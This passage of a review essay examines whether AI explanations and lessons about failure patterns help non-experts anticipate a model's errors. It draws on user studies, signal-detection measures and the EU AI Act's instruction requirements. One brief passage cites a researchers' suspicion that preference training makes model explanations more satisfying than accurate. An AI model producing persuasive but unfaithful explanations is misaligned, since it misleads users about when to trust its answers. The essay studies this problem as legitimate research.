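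The design also has weaknesses. Participants saw the same questions twice, and no control group answered them twice without the teaching, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the questions again. The researchers first tried to recruit online, but in a pilot with six people they trusted only two to have understood the task. They then recruited their own contacts, who were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Many of these people knew far more about language models than an ordinary user does. The study took up to 75 minutes, which is a lot to ask of someone who needs help with a small task such as writing an email.

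Stringham and colleagues suggest that vague descriptions may explain why the earlier experiment found no benefit. But their own participants learnt from the same descriptions, so if that improvement was real, vagueness cannot be the whole explanation and the change of measure must also have mattered.

### Whether better models leave anything to teach

Critics of advance teaching can object that it works best for weak systems. A poor model fails in large areas that are easy to describe. As models improve, developers fix those areas first, and the remaining errors are too scattered for a short list to cover. The next version also makes any existing list out of date.

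Stringham and colleagues provide some support for this. They compared several models on 4,900 school mathematics problems, sorted by the skill each required. GPT-3.5 had five skills with an error ratio of at least 0.5, which together accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors. The researchers point out that one pattern is easier to remember than five. It is also less useful, because a user who learnt it would still be unprepared for almost nine in ten of GPT-4o's errors. The single pattern was no easier to find, either. No method's description of it averaged more than 3.67 out of 5, and one method produced no result.

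The comparison probably understates how much remains to teach. The researchers left out one skill, on which accuracy was zero, because it would have distorted the analysis. But the most valuable thing for users to know is which kinds of problem a model always gets wrong.

The threshold matters too. Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of questions overall but on 20% of questions about drug doses for children. The error ratio for those questions is 0.25, so a threshold of 0.5 would exclude them, although their error rate is ten times the average. Stringham and colleagues acknowledge that finding the rare failures of accurate models may require a lower threshold. Teaching could then still be worthwhile for better models, but users would have to check more answers that turned out to be right. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are several generations old, so the comparison may indicate a trend but doesn't show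 how current systems perform.

Replacing outdated training is more a practical problem than a fundamental one. Linja produced her Tesla training in under six weeks without access to a car or its software, and automation could make this faster. She also suggests giving experienced users a card that explains what an update has changed. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) likewise recommends telling users about changes to a model so they know when to adjust their expectations. But these notices work only if the company knows which problems its update has introduced.

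Outdated lessons can lead users to avoid using a system for things it can now do, or to trust it in situations where it has started to fail. Linja's suggestions for other systems include a rule that ChatGPT has information only up to a certain date. Many chatbots can now search the web, so a user who still believed the rule might needlessly avoid asking about recent events. An update that introduces a new failure is more dangerous. A driver who had carefully learnt last year's list of failures might be less watchful at a junction because junctions were not on it.

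### What European law requires instructions to say

Teaching users in advance has some legal backing. Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to come with instructions for use. A system counts as high-risk if it serves certain sensitive purposes, such as selecting job applicants or assessing people's credit, or is a safety component of certain regulated products.

The instructions must describe the system's capabilities and limitations, including the accuracy users can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. They must also describe circumstances in which the system's intended use, or misuse the provider could reasonably foresee, could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, they must state how well the system performs for particular groups of people. All of this must be clear to the intended readers.

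A provider that knew its diagnostic software did worse on blurred scans would therefore have to say so, which is close to stating a failure pattern. But Article 13 does not require the provider to test whether readers can recognise the pattern in a new scan, the step where Stringham and colleagues' participants went wrong.

The instructions are for "deployers", meaning people and organisations that use a system under their own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. That includes a hospital, whose doctors would normally learn about the system's limits through it, but not a private car owner. The Act also leaves most requirements for AI in cars to separate vehicle-approval legislation, so Article 13 would not oblige Tesla to give its customers a list like the one Tesla owners compiled.

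The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that entered into force that July (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products.

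## The case that explanations raise confidence more than foresight

Instructions and tutorials describe a system's limits in general, but most explanations people see accompany a particular answer. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord can deduct the cost of repainting from her deposit. The chatbot answers yes and adds a clear paragraph about wear and tear and the usual terms of a lease. She knows no housing law, so she has little else to judge the answer by.

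Sceptics expect the explanation to make the tenant more confident without making her better at telling whether the answer is right. They argue that it makes the answer look like the product of reasoning, and that she takes this as a sign that the answer is correct, as she might if a solicitor had given her reasons. But a language model can generate equally fluent explanations for right and wrong answers, so they conclude that her confidence also rises for wrong answers, when it ought to fall.

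Much depends on the claim about fluency. If explanations of wrong answers were usually less convincing, the tenant would be right to trust the convincing ones. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows by how much:

odds that the answer is right, after reading = odds before reading × (share of right answers with a convincing explanation ÷ share of wrong answers with one)

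Suppose a chatbot gets 80% of housing questions right, so the odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1. If 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones come with a convincing explanation, a convincing explanation triples those odds to 12 to 1, a probability of about 92%. An unconvincing one lowers the probability to about 36%, which is a useful warning. But if 90% of right and wrong answers alike come with a convincing explanation, a user learns nothing from it and should stay 80% confident, though sceptics think the user will become more confident anyway.

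Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that readable and persuasive explanations may give users unjustified confidence if they are not faithful. Users may not notice when an explanation is unfaithful. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw responses one at a time trusted those with unfaithful explanations as much as those with genuine ones.

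### The turning point in 2021

For some years, experiments seemed to favour explanations. People made more accurate decisions with an AI system that explained its recommendations, in tasks ranging from medical diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) marked a turning point in the debate by identifying a flaw in this evidence.

In the studies they reviewed, the system alone did better than the person and the system together. In one, people distinguished genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with 51.1% accuracy by themselves and 74.6% with the system's help, but the system alone scored 87.0%. People could have improved by agreeing with it more often, without knowing when it was wrong.

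Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the system were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or to answer 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The system was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the system's recommendation and a confidence score, and the rest also saw an explanation. For most reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the system, and for the logic questions, it was a short written argument.

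People who saw the system's recommendation and confidence score did better than either people or the system alone. On beer reviews, they reached 89% accuracy, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the system. Adding explanations did not significantly improve team accuracy on any task, and on beer reviews teams with explanations reached 88%. Explanations of the system's recommendation made people more accurate when the system was right, but less accurate when it was wrong on beer reviews or logic questions.

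This supports the sceptics' claim that people treat an explanation as evidence of correctness. The confidence scores may show why explanations added so little. In each set of reviews, seven of the system's eight errors were among the 25 reviews with the lowest confidence scores. A participant who took extra care over those reviews would have checked nearly all the errors without reading any explanation.

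Book reviews were a partial exception. When the system was wrong about a book, explaining its recommendation raised participants' accuracy by about 5% compared with showing only its confidence. Most people could recognise these errors without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing them taught participants to rely on the system less. Participants could learn this because they found out after every review whether they had been right, whereas the tenant may never find out whether the chatbot was right about her deposit.

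Later reviews report mixed results. Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found conflicting evidence on whether feature attributions help. They warn that people may read explanations superficially and treat the presence of one as a sign of accuracy, and they recommend designing explanations to inform rather than convince. They also cite a study in which people detected more errors when they had more time. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes some studies in which complicated explanations or explanations that left out uncertainty misled people, and another in which causal explanations helped them recognise when a system was unreliable. Both reviews are selective, so they can't show how often each outcome occurs.

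### Helpful explanations and undetected errors

The explanations of reviews were highlighted words rather than fluent prose. Palod and colleagues' May 2026 study used explanations written by language models, and it is the most direct test of whether such explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They recruited 125 people who had finished high school and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem.

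Each participant saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes a long intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before answering. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw either the reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

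The main measure was false trust, the share of the answers people accepted that were actually wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

The table also shows how often people said that the explanation helped them understand how the model had reached its answer.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
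| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | not asked |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 72.4% |

People rated the one-sided argument most helpful, but they also accepted the most wrong answers with it. The way Palod and colleagues produced these arguments helps to explain why. They asked a second language model to explain why each answer was correct, even when it wasn't. These arguments could not show how the first model had reached its answers. They were short and raised no doubts, so they were easy to follow and gave readers no reason to object. Palod and colleagues also suspect that training models to produce responses people like makes their explanations more satisfying than accurate.

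Reasoning traces, by contrast, are long and often double back on themselves. Participants accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they found it unhelpful. Yet their judgements were correct more often when they found it unhelpful (66.7%, against 55.8%). Difficulty with the trace seems to have given some participants a good reason to doubt the answer.

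Participants who saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers and had the lowest false trust. They also tied with those who saw the trace for the highest share of correct judgements, about 60%. After adjusting for differences between participants and problems, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with the one-sided argument as with both sides, a statistically significant difference.

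Palod and colleagues go further and claim that explanations increased false trust compared with no explanation. Their figures show the opposite, since false trust was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw only the answer. They attribute this to participants knowing too little to judge an answer on its own. People did accept more wrong answers with the one-sided argument than with no explanation, but the difference was under four percentage points, with about 100 judgements in each group, and could easily be due to chance.

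The one-sided argument also raised acceptance of right answers by almost 14 points, so it probably conveyed some useful information. The study therefore supports a weaker version of the sceptics' argument. People often accept wrong answers that come with a fluent defence, and their helpfulness ratings do not reveal the problem. The study does not show that people would have done better with no explanation.

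### Predicting what a model will answer next

Palod and colleagues asked people to judge answers they could already see, so they did not test foresight. Hong and Roth came closer in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026). They showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question, a follow-up question, and the answer to the first question from GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. Participants predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

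Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 with explanations, while accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634. Guessing would give about 0.5. The extra 0.02 amounts to about 15 more correct predictions out of 700.

The gain varied with the type of follow-up question. For four types, Hong and Roth changed the original question in a set way, using GPT-4 to write the changed premises. For the other three, they asked a language model for a variant. Each row of the table covers 100 predictions.

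| Type of follow-up | Example of the change | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added context | An unnamed pet becomes a large wild tiger | 76% | 82% |
| Changed word | Outrunning a car becomes outrunning a sports car | 76% | 80% |
| Changed premise | France has a president instead of a king | 36% | 40% |
| Changed quantity | "All birds" becomes "some birds" | 82% | 84% |
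| Written by GPT-4 | Varied | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | Varied | 58% | 58% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | Varied | 56% | 54% |

People improved most on questions with added context, but by only six predictions, so the ranking could easily change in a larger study. When the premise changed, they did worse than guessing in both phases. They probably had trouble working out how the model would respond to the new situation, and the explanation of its original answer often didn't mention what had changed.

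The participants' written reasons show how explanations helped or misled them. In one case, GPT-4's explanation mentioned programmes that provide free or cheap school lunches to eligible pupils. The participant used this to predict the model's answer to a question about how many pupils are guaranteed lunch, to which the same criterion applied. In another case, the explanation compared postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs, and the participant inferred that GPT-4's answer would be that police officers are in danger. Hong and Roth cite this as a plausible detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. Such details sometimes led people to abandon a correct prediction.

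Hong and Roth describe the benefit as modest and uneven but conclude that explanations can help people understand a model, which is a fair reading of the accuracy figures. The confidence figures are more worrying, because people felt much better able to predict the model but were barely better at it. However, the study had no comparison group that went through both phases without explanations, so some of the confidence may have come from practice or a second look. It also did not separate GPT-4's right answers from its wrong ones, so it tests whether confidence rises more than foresight but not whether confidence rises most where the model fails.

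### How knowing the right answer can get in the way

Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, found that knowing the right answer can make it harder for people to predict that a system will get it wrong.

Participants first saw 16 decisions by an app that judged whether drinkers were over the legal limit to drive. Each case gave details such as the drinker's weight, how much they had drunk and whether they had eaten, along with the app's decision and a reason for it. Participants then predicted the app's decisions on 16 new cases without explanations. Others did the same with an app that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. Its cases used the same numbers, but with technical labels that meant little to most people.

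When the apps worked correctly, people predicted 66% of the decisions about drinking and 56% of those about chemicals. In another experiment, with 184 new participants, Celar and Byrne reversed every decision and explanation. The drinking app might now declare someone under the limit *because* she had drunk on an empty stomach. People then predicted only 42% of the decisions about drinking, below the 50% expected from guessing, and 52% of those about chemicals.

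Participants appear to have worked out whether each drinker was really over the limit and assumed that the app would agree. Someone whose own knowledge gives the right answer in 58% of cases will match a completely reversed system in the other 42%. Reversing each prediction would have raised the group's score to 58%. People knew less about chemicals, so they had fewer beliefs that could mislead them.

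Participants had probably noticed that something was wrong, since they rated the reversed explanations about drinking as less helpful than those about chemicals, where false reasons looked plausible enough. But they did not predict that the app would make similar mistakes again. Celar and Byrne suggest that people expect such a system to be trying to reach the correct decision and to be capable of it. Similarly, the driver at the red light knows the car ought to stop, and she will expect it to unless she has learnt where it doesn't.

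Participants were also more confident in their predictions about drinking than about chemicals, although their drinking predictions were worse. They were probably confident in their own knowledge rather than in the app, and the explanations may not have affected their confidence. Every participant received explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have done better or worse without them. It does show that recognising a bad explanation is not enough to foresee the next error. Real systems are also rarely wrong every time, and occasional errors would be harder to learn from than a complete reversal.

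In the experiment with correct decisions, people also rated explanations of the form "she would have been over the limit if..." as more helpful than those of the form "she was under the limit because...", but they predicted the app's decisions equally well with both. As in the study of exam problems, people were poor judges of what helped them.

### Whether other explanations escape the objection

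Defenders reply that the sceptics have tested the wrong kind of explanation. The chatbot's paragraph justifies one answer about one deposit. Unsurprisingly, it doesn't show the tenant which housing questions the chatbot gets wrong, because nobody designed it to. CW-Net's concept display and lessons about failure patterns are more plausible sources of foresight, and the experiments on justifications do not test them.

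This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses all explanations, but the sceptics' evidence still matters because the explanations people usually see from a language model are justifications. Celar and Byrne's results also raise a problem for the alternatives, since participants who saw 16 examples of a very simple failure pattern still relied on their own knowledge. But nobody had told them the pattern, so the experiment is better evidence against leaving people to discover a system's limits than against teaching them those limits.

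Another reply is that explanations should help users check an answer instead of persuading them to accept it. If the chatbot linked to the rule on deposits, the tenant could read whether it covered repainting. Some evidence supports this. Palod and colleagues report that Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that explanations increased people's reliance on right and wrong answers alike, whereas sources and inconsistencies in the model's responses reduced their reliance on wrong ones. *AI Knows Best?* also reports that people are more likely to question a decision when its visual and written explanations conflict. Inconsistencies like these give users a reason to look for independent evidence, which a source can provide.

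But users need time and knowledge to check an answer, and those who already have enough knowledge may not need an explanation. In the false-trust study, participants who said they immediately knew the answer judged 80% of the model's answers correctly when they saw no explanation. With arguments on both sides, they judged 61.5% correctly, although there were few such cases. Checking also deals with only one answer at a time. The tenant who catches an error about repainting still has to work out whether to expect another when she asks about eviction.

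Two-sided explanations require less knowledge from users, because the system supplies reasons to doubt its verdict. Bansal and colleagues had already tested a version of this idea. Some participants always saw highlighted evidence for both possible verdicts on a review, while others saw it only when the system's confidence was low. The second group agreed with the system less often in those cases, as the researchers had hoped, but the combined accuracy of people and system did not improve. Participants might have become more suspicious without knowing what the right answer was.

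The two studies also used different baselines. Palod and colleagues found that arguments on both sides led to better judgements than a bare answer. Bansal and colleagues found no advantage for their explanations over a recommendation with a confidence score. A second argument may therefore have much the same effect as telling users that the system is unsure. An experiment comparing a language model's two-sided arguments with a reliable confidence score would help settle this.

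It is also unclear how much two-sided arguments help the people who know least. In the false-trust study, these arguments worked best for participants who thought they might solve the problem given more time. This group judged correctly 64.0% of the time, and their false trust was 35.7%. Among those who could not solve the problem, the reasoning trace did slightly better than the two-sided argument on both measures. Perhaps telling a serious objection from a weak one takes some knowledge of the subject, which complete novices lack.

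The objections can be weak. For one problem that the model had solved correctly, the case against the answer consisted mostly of errors that someone might make, such as forgetting to divide by two, and did not identify an error in the solution. If a model can always produce such a list, the list will make right answers look doubtful too. Across the study, people who saw both sides accepted 11 percentage points fewer wrong answers than those who saw the one-sided argument, but also six points fewer right ones.

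Rejecting right answers would matter more with a more accurate system. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, and people accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study. With arguments on both sides, they would accept about five of the ten wrong answers and reject about 29 of the 90 right ones. With the one-sided argument, they would accept about six wrong answers and reject about 23 right ones. Adding the opposing argument would therefore prevent roughly one mistake for every six extra right answers rejected. These numbers are only a rough guide, because people would probably accept more answers of both kinds from a system they knew to be accurate. This trade-off might still be worthwhile for a question about drug doses, where a doubtful patient can ask a pharmacist.

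## How the choice of measure changes the answer

An explanation that stops people accepting a system's wrong answers may also make them reject right ones, so whether it has worked depends on what researchers measure. Much of the disagreement about explanations comes from this choice. Supporters of live explanations and of advance teaching mostly cite people's predictions of what a system will do, while sceptics mostly cite the decisions people make with its help. Both sets of results can be true because they come from different measures.

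*Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments on users' trust, groups the experiments' measures into four categories: trust and reliance, understanding, satisfaction, and task performance. It has no separate category for predicting failures. Another survey, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), lists nearly twenty studies that asked people to predict a system's output but only one that asked them to predict its failures.

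### What each measure can miss

The table applies eight measures to the driver at the red light.

| Measure | What the driver does | Why a good score may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Rates how clear or helpful an explanation is | She may like an explanation that has taught her nothing |
| Trust | Rates how far she trusts the car | She may trust it at the junctions where it fails |
| Agreement with a stated belief | Rates a claim about why the car stopped | She may drop a false belief and still not know when the car will fail |
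| Forward simulation | Predicts what the car will do at a new junction | She may predict all the correct stops and miss the one failure |
| Error-prediction accuracy | Predicts whether the car will handle a new junction correctly | She may score well by always answering yes |
| Naming weak regions | States the conditions in which the car fails most | She may not recognise those conditions on the road |
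| Reliance | Lets the car continue or takes over | She may take over before a failure only because she takes over everywhere |
| Team accuracy | Gets through junctions safely together with the car | The car's skill or her own driving may account for the result |

Satisfaction and trust are the easiest to measure, since they need only a short questionnaire. But *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) found that people do not necessarily perform better with the systems they prefer and trust more. Agreement ratings, such as those in the first CW-Net study, come closer to measuring what people believe about a system, but they concern something the system has already done.

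Reliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is a feeling. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) describes three measures of reliance: overreliance (following the system when it is wrong), under-reliance (ignoring it when it is right) and appropriate reliance (following it only when it is right). Some researchers count how often people agree with the system and treat this as an objective measure of trust, but that count rises whether people accept more right answers or more wrong ones.

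Forward simulation asks people to predict a system's output on a new input. In *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (2023), for example, participants predicted a car's next sequence of actions in four situations, before and after an explanation. This is a much better test than a questionnaire because people have to use what they have learnt. But they can still predict correctly for the wrong reason, as Motional's safety driver did with the cyclist.

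In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict whether a simulated AI would put a wavy line in class A or class B. The AI's choice depended on whether one short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. Similar peaks and valleys elsewhere made that stretch hard to find, so a heat map highlighted it, more accurately for some groups than for others. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted 20 more without feedback.

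People with fully correct heat maps predicted 69% of the AI's decisions, compared with 50% for guessing. When the highlighted area overlapped the right stretch by only 55%, people predicted 52.5%, yet 37% of those with these poor heat maps agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Among the 51 people with correct heat maps, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions, but only 12 of those 23 could name the rule. Of the other 11, nine described a wrong pattern and two described none, perhaps partly because a shape in a wavy line is hard to put into words.

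The simulated AI also never made a mistake, so a participant could have predicted all 20 decisions without foreseeing a failure.

### Why hits and false alarms need separate scores

The percentage of correct answers can also be misleading when people are asked to predict whether a system will be right or wrong. Suppose the system is right on 90 of 100 cases. User A predicts success every time, so she is right about 90 cases. User B flags 15 cases as likely failures, of which seven are failures and eight are not. She is right about those seven and the 82 successes she did not flag, a total of 89. A therefore has slightly higher error-prediction accuracy, although B foresaw seven of the ten failures and A foresaw none.

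The difference becomes visible when researchers report two rates, which *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) uses to assess recommender systems that explain their suggestions. Applied to failures, they are:

hit rate = failures flagged ÷ all failures

false-alarm rate = successes flagged ÷ all successes

User B has a hit rate of 7 ÷ 10, or 70%, and a false-alarm rate of 8 ÷ 90, or about 9%. Neither rate is enough by itself, because flagging every case gives a hit rate of 100% and flagging none gives a false-alarm rate of 0%. The table adds two invented cases to the comparison.

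| User | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Error-prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, who always predicts success | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 90% |
| B | 7 of 10 | 8 of 90 | 89% |
| B, after a warning to be careful | 9 of 10 | 25 of 90 | 74% |
| C, who always predicts failure | 10 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 10% |

The warning appears to have helped B, since she now foresees nine failures instead of seven. But she may only have become quicker to flag a case. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates these possibilities. Sensitivity is how well someone distinguishes failures from successes, and bias is how readily she calls something a failure. A common measure of sensitivity is

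*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Before the warning, B's sensitivity is 0.52 − (−1.35) = 1.87. After it, her sensitivity is 1.28 − (−0.59), which is also 1.87. The warning has made her more cautious without making her any better at telling which cases will fail. A researcher who reported only hits would call it a success, and one who reported only accuracy would call it harmful.

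*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the same theory to people who must detect inaccurate or unfair outputs. But researchers do not all use its terms the same way. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit means accepting correct advice and a false alarm means accepting incorrect advice. By those definitions, if B accepts every case she does not flag, her original hit rate is 91% and her false-alarm rate is 30%.

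### Feeling able to predict a system

People can also feel that they can predict a system when they cannot. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) presents a questionnaire that measures this feeling so that researchers can compare it with people's actual predictions.

The questionnaire started as 60 candidate statements, based partly on what 40 online workers had said about understanding and predicting AI systems. After six experts reviewed the statements and 25 people explained how they interpreted them, 12 remained. A study with 200 people then reduced these to six. Users rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the average is the score for perceived predictability. The table paraphrases the statements.

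| Aspect of predictability | The two statements |
|---|---|
| Having seen enough | I have seen enough responses to predict the system; I know from past responses what it will probably do |
| Consistency | I can tell why it makes its decisions; its behaviour follows a consistent pattern |
| Overall predictability | It behaves predictably; I can tell which responses are likely |

The 200 people in that first study saw a fictional program sort coloured shapes into class A or class B. The program's five versions differed in how many examples people saw and how consistently it behaved. People rated the most consistent version about two points higher for predictability than the most random one. Their ratings therefore matched real differences in the program, at least when they had only its behaviour to judge by.

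For the second study, Schuff and colleagues recruited another 200 people and used a working program that classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative. The program scored each word and added up the scores. It handled negation badly, so it classified "Not bad!" as negative. It also treated "don't" differently from "do not", and classified "I don't like it!" as positive.

Of the 200 people, 150 saw this program with no explanation, a heat map of the important words, or a bar chart of their importance. Half of each group could also type their own sentences. The other 50 had no explanations and saw a version that added random noise to the word scores. Everyone studied 20 examples, half of them errors, and then predicted the program's verdicts on 20 new sentences.

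People with heat maps felt better able to predict the program than people with bar charts, although the two displays contained the same information. The type of explanation had no significant effect on how many verdicts people predicted correctly. Adding randomness significantly reduced the number of correct predictions but didn't change how well people felt they could predict the program.

The heat-map group felt only slightly more able to predict the program than the group with no explanation, and the difference was not quite significant (*p* = 0.06). So the evidence that an explanation's format affects this feeling is stronger than the evidence that having an explanation does. With 25 people in each group, the study also cannot rule out a modest benefit to actual prediction. In the researchers' statistical model, the share of correct predictions was four to five percentage points higher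 with either kind of explanation than with none, but this difference was not significant.

The effect of randomness is more troubling, because people who cannot tell that a system has become less predictable have no reason to watch it more closely. Schuff and colleagues suggest that participants judged each review for themselves and mistook their familiarity with the language for an understanding of the program. Participants in the study with coloured shapes had no such knowledge to rely on, and they noticed the randomness.

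Perceived predictability was also a poor guide to performance, since its simple correlation with correct predictions was only 0.05. After allowing for trust and other factors, the researchers found that people who felt more able to predict the program predicted it somewhat better. People who trusted it more predicted it worse, probably because the program misclassified ten of the 20 new sentences. A participant who trusted it to classify every sentence correctly would have predicted only half of its verdicts correctly. Separate scores for the ten errors and the ten correct verdicts would have shown whether anyone foresaw the failures, but Schuff and colleagues report only the total.

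### Finding the weak regions of a model

Another way to test foresight is to ask people where a model goes wrong. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, built a model with known weak regions. It uses the weather, the season and the time of day to predict how many bicycles people will rent in a given hour. The researchers trained it on a small part of the data, so it learnt some implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong wind. They located its weak regions by comparing it with a model trained on all the data.

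The researchers recruited 42 people whose jobs involved making decisions and told them that the bicycle model was imperfect. All participants saw graphs of how each factor affected the model's predictions. One group could also ask questions of an assistant based on a large language model, which could query the bicycle model to answer them. The other group had a fixed set of written questions and answers about how to read the graphs.

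Participants first estimated rentals for 16 cases, eight of which the model predicted well and eight badly, and received feedback after each one. They then estimated rentals for new cases without feedback or assistance. Finally, they answered eight questions about how the model worked and eight about where it was weak.

| Result | Conversational assistant | Written answers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
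| Average error in estimated rentals | 100.73 | 97.87 | 120.56 for the model alone |
| Correct answers about how the model works | 50% | 47% | 20% by guessing |
| Correct answers about its weak regions | 34% | 31% | 17% by guessing |

No difference between the two kinds of assistance was significant. Kruschel and colleagues do not expect a much larger sample to change this, but 42 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. The experiment also had no group without assistance, so it cannot show whether either kind helped.

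Participants did well when judged by their estimates, which beat the model's by a clear margin, but they missed about two-thirds of the questions about its weak regions. They may have corrected many of the model's errors with common sense. For example, someone who knows that few people cycle in a gale can lower an estimate for a windy day without learning that the model is unreliable in high wind. Kruschel and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish the use of common sense from learning about the model or picking up rules specific to the task.

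Asking people to name a weak region is a demanding test that can underestimate what they know. Someone may sense that a particular estimate is wrong but be unable to pick the right range of wind speeds from a list of six. The reverse also happens. Participants in Stringham and colleagues' study learnt descriptions of a model's failures but applied them to the wrong questions. A good test would therefore include new cases as well as questions about general conditions.

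### When foresight does not improve team accuracy

Participants in the bicycle experiment could improve on a bad estimate because they knew something about cycling. Someone who suspects an error in an unfamiliar subject may not have a better answer. This may be why the lessons that Stringham and colleagues tested did not raise team accuracy in an earlier experiment.

User B shows how this works. Suppose she accepts the system's answer in the 85 cases she did not flag, of which 82 are right, and answers the 15 flagged cases herself. If she gets a share *p* of those right, then

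team accuracy = (82 + 15*p*) ÷ 100

The system alone scores 90%, so B improves on it only if she gets more than eight of the 15 flagged cases right. If she gets 80% of them right, the team scores 94%. If the questions have four possible answers and she has to guess, she gets about 25% right and the team scores about 86%. User A, who accepts everything, scores 90%, so A's team does better than B's when B has to guess, even though B foresaw seven failures and A foresaw none.

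Even someone who anticipates every failure may not improve team accuracy much. Suppose a system answers 90 of 100 four-option questions correctly. A person who flagged exactly the ten failures and guessed among the three remaining answers to each would raise team accuracy from 90% to about 93%. With yes-or-no questions, team accuracy would reach 100%, because knowing that an answer is wrong reveals the right one.

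Stringham and colleagues point out that a user who feels unsure about a task might also defer to a model even when she knows the model is likely to make a mistake. They leave open how to help people who realise that they should not use a model but cannot do the task themselves. Outside a laboratory, such a person could ask an expert or put off the decision. If an experiment requires an immediate answer, her score does not reflect that she knew she needed help.

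*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) contains an example of team accuracy hiding an improvement. Participants answered questions from a law school admission test with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only the model's answer were right on 62.5% of the questions the model got right and 27.5% of those it got wrong. Those who also saw its predicted probabilities were right on 55% and 35%. They corrected more of the model's errors but rejected more of its correct answers, so their overall accuracy was slightly lower, at 47% compared with 48.5%.

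Explanations written by a large language model did much better. People who saw them agreed with the model more often when it was right, and recovered from its errors more often, than people with any other kind of help. Their accuracy was 72.5%, the only result above the model's own 60%. Results on team accuracy therefore do not always support sceptics of explanations, although Bansal and colleagues found no such benefit from written arguments about the same kind of question.

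### What a decisive test would look like

No study described so far has all the features needed to settle whether explanations help non-experts anticipate failures. Suppose researchers want to test whether explanations help ordinary drivers foresee that an automated car will run a red light. They would first run the car's software on recordings of several thousand junctions to learn where it fails and which failures form patterns. They would then recruit 400 licensed drivers who had never used such a car, excluding engineers and students on AI courses because the question is about non-experts.

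The researchers would randomly assign the drivers to four groups. A control group would watch recorded drives and see how each one ended. Two other groups would watch the same drives, one with a live display of what the car was responding to and the other after a short lesson on its failure patterns. The fourth group would see a convincing but false display, to check whether people benefit from accurate information or merely respond to being given an explanation. All groups would spend the same amount of time, since people also learn from watching a system and from practice.

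Everyone would then see 80 new clips, 20 of which ended in a failure. Some successes would closely resemble the failures, such as junctions with several signals side by side that the car handled well. Some failures would fit none of the patterns in the lesson, to test how far its benefits extend. Each clip would freeze before the car's speed revealed the outcome, and the driver would predict what the car would do and whether that would be correct.

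Failures would be far more common in these clips than on the road, which could make people unusually suspicious. Kruschel and colleagues recognise a similar problem in their experiment, where the model predicted half of the practice cases badly, and plan to use a more realistic error rate. In the driving test, the researchers could show some drivers a longer set of clips with only a few failures and compare their answers with the other drivers'.

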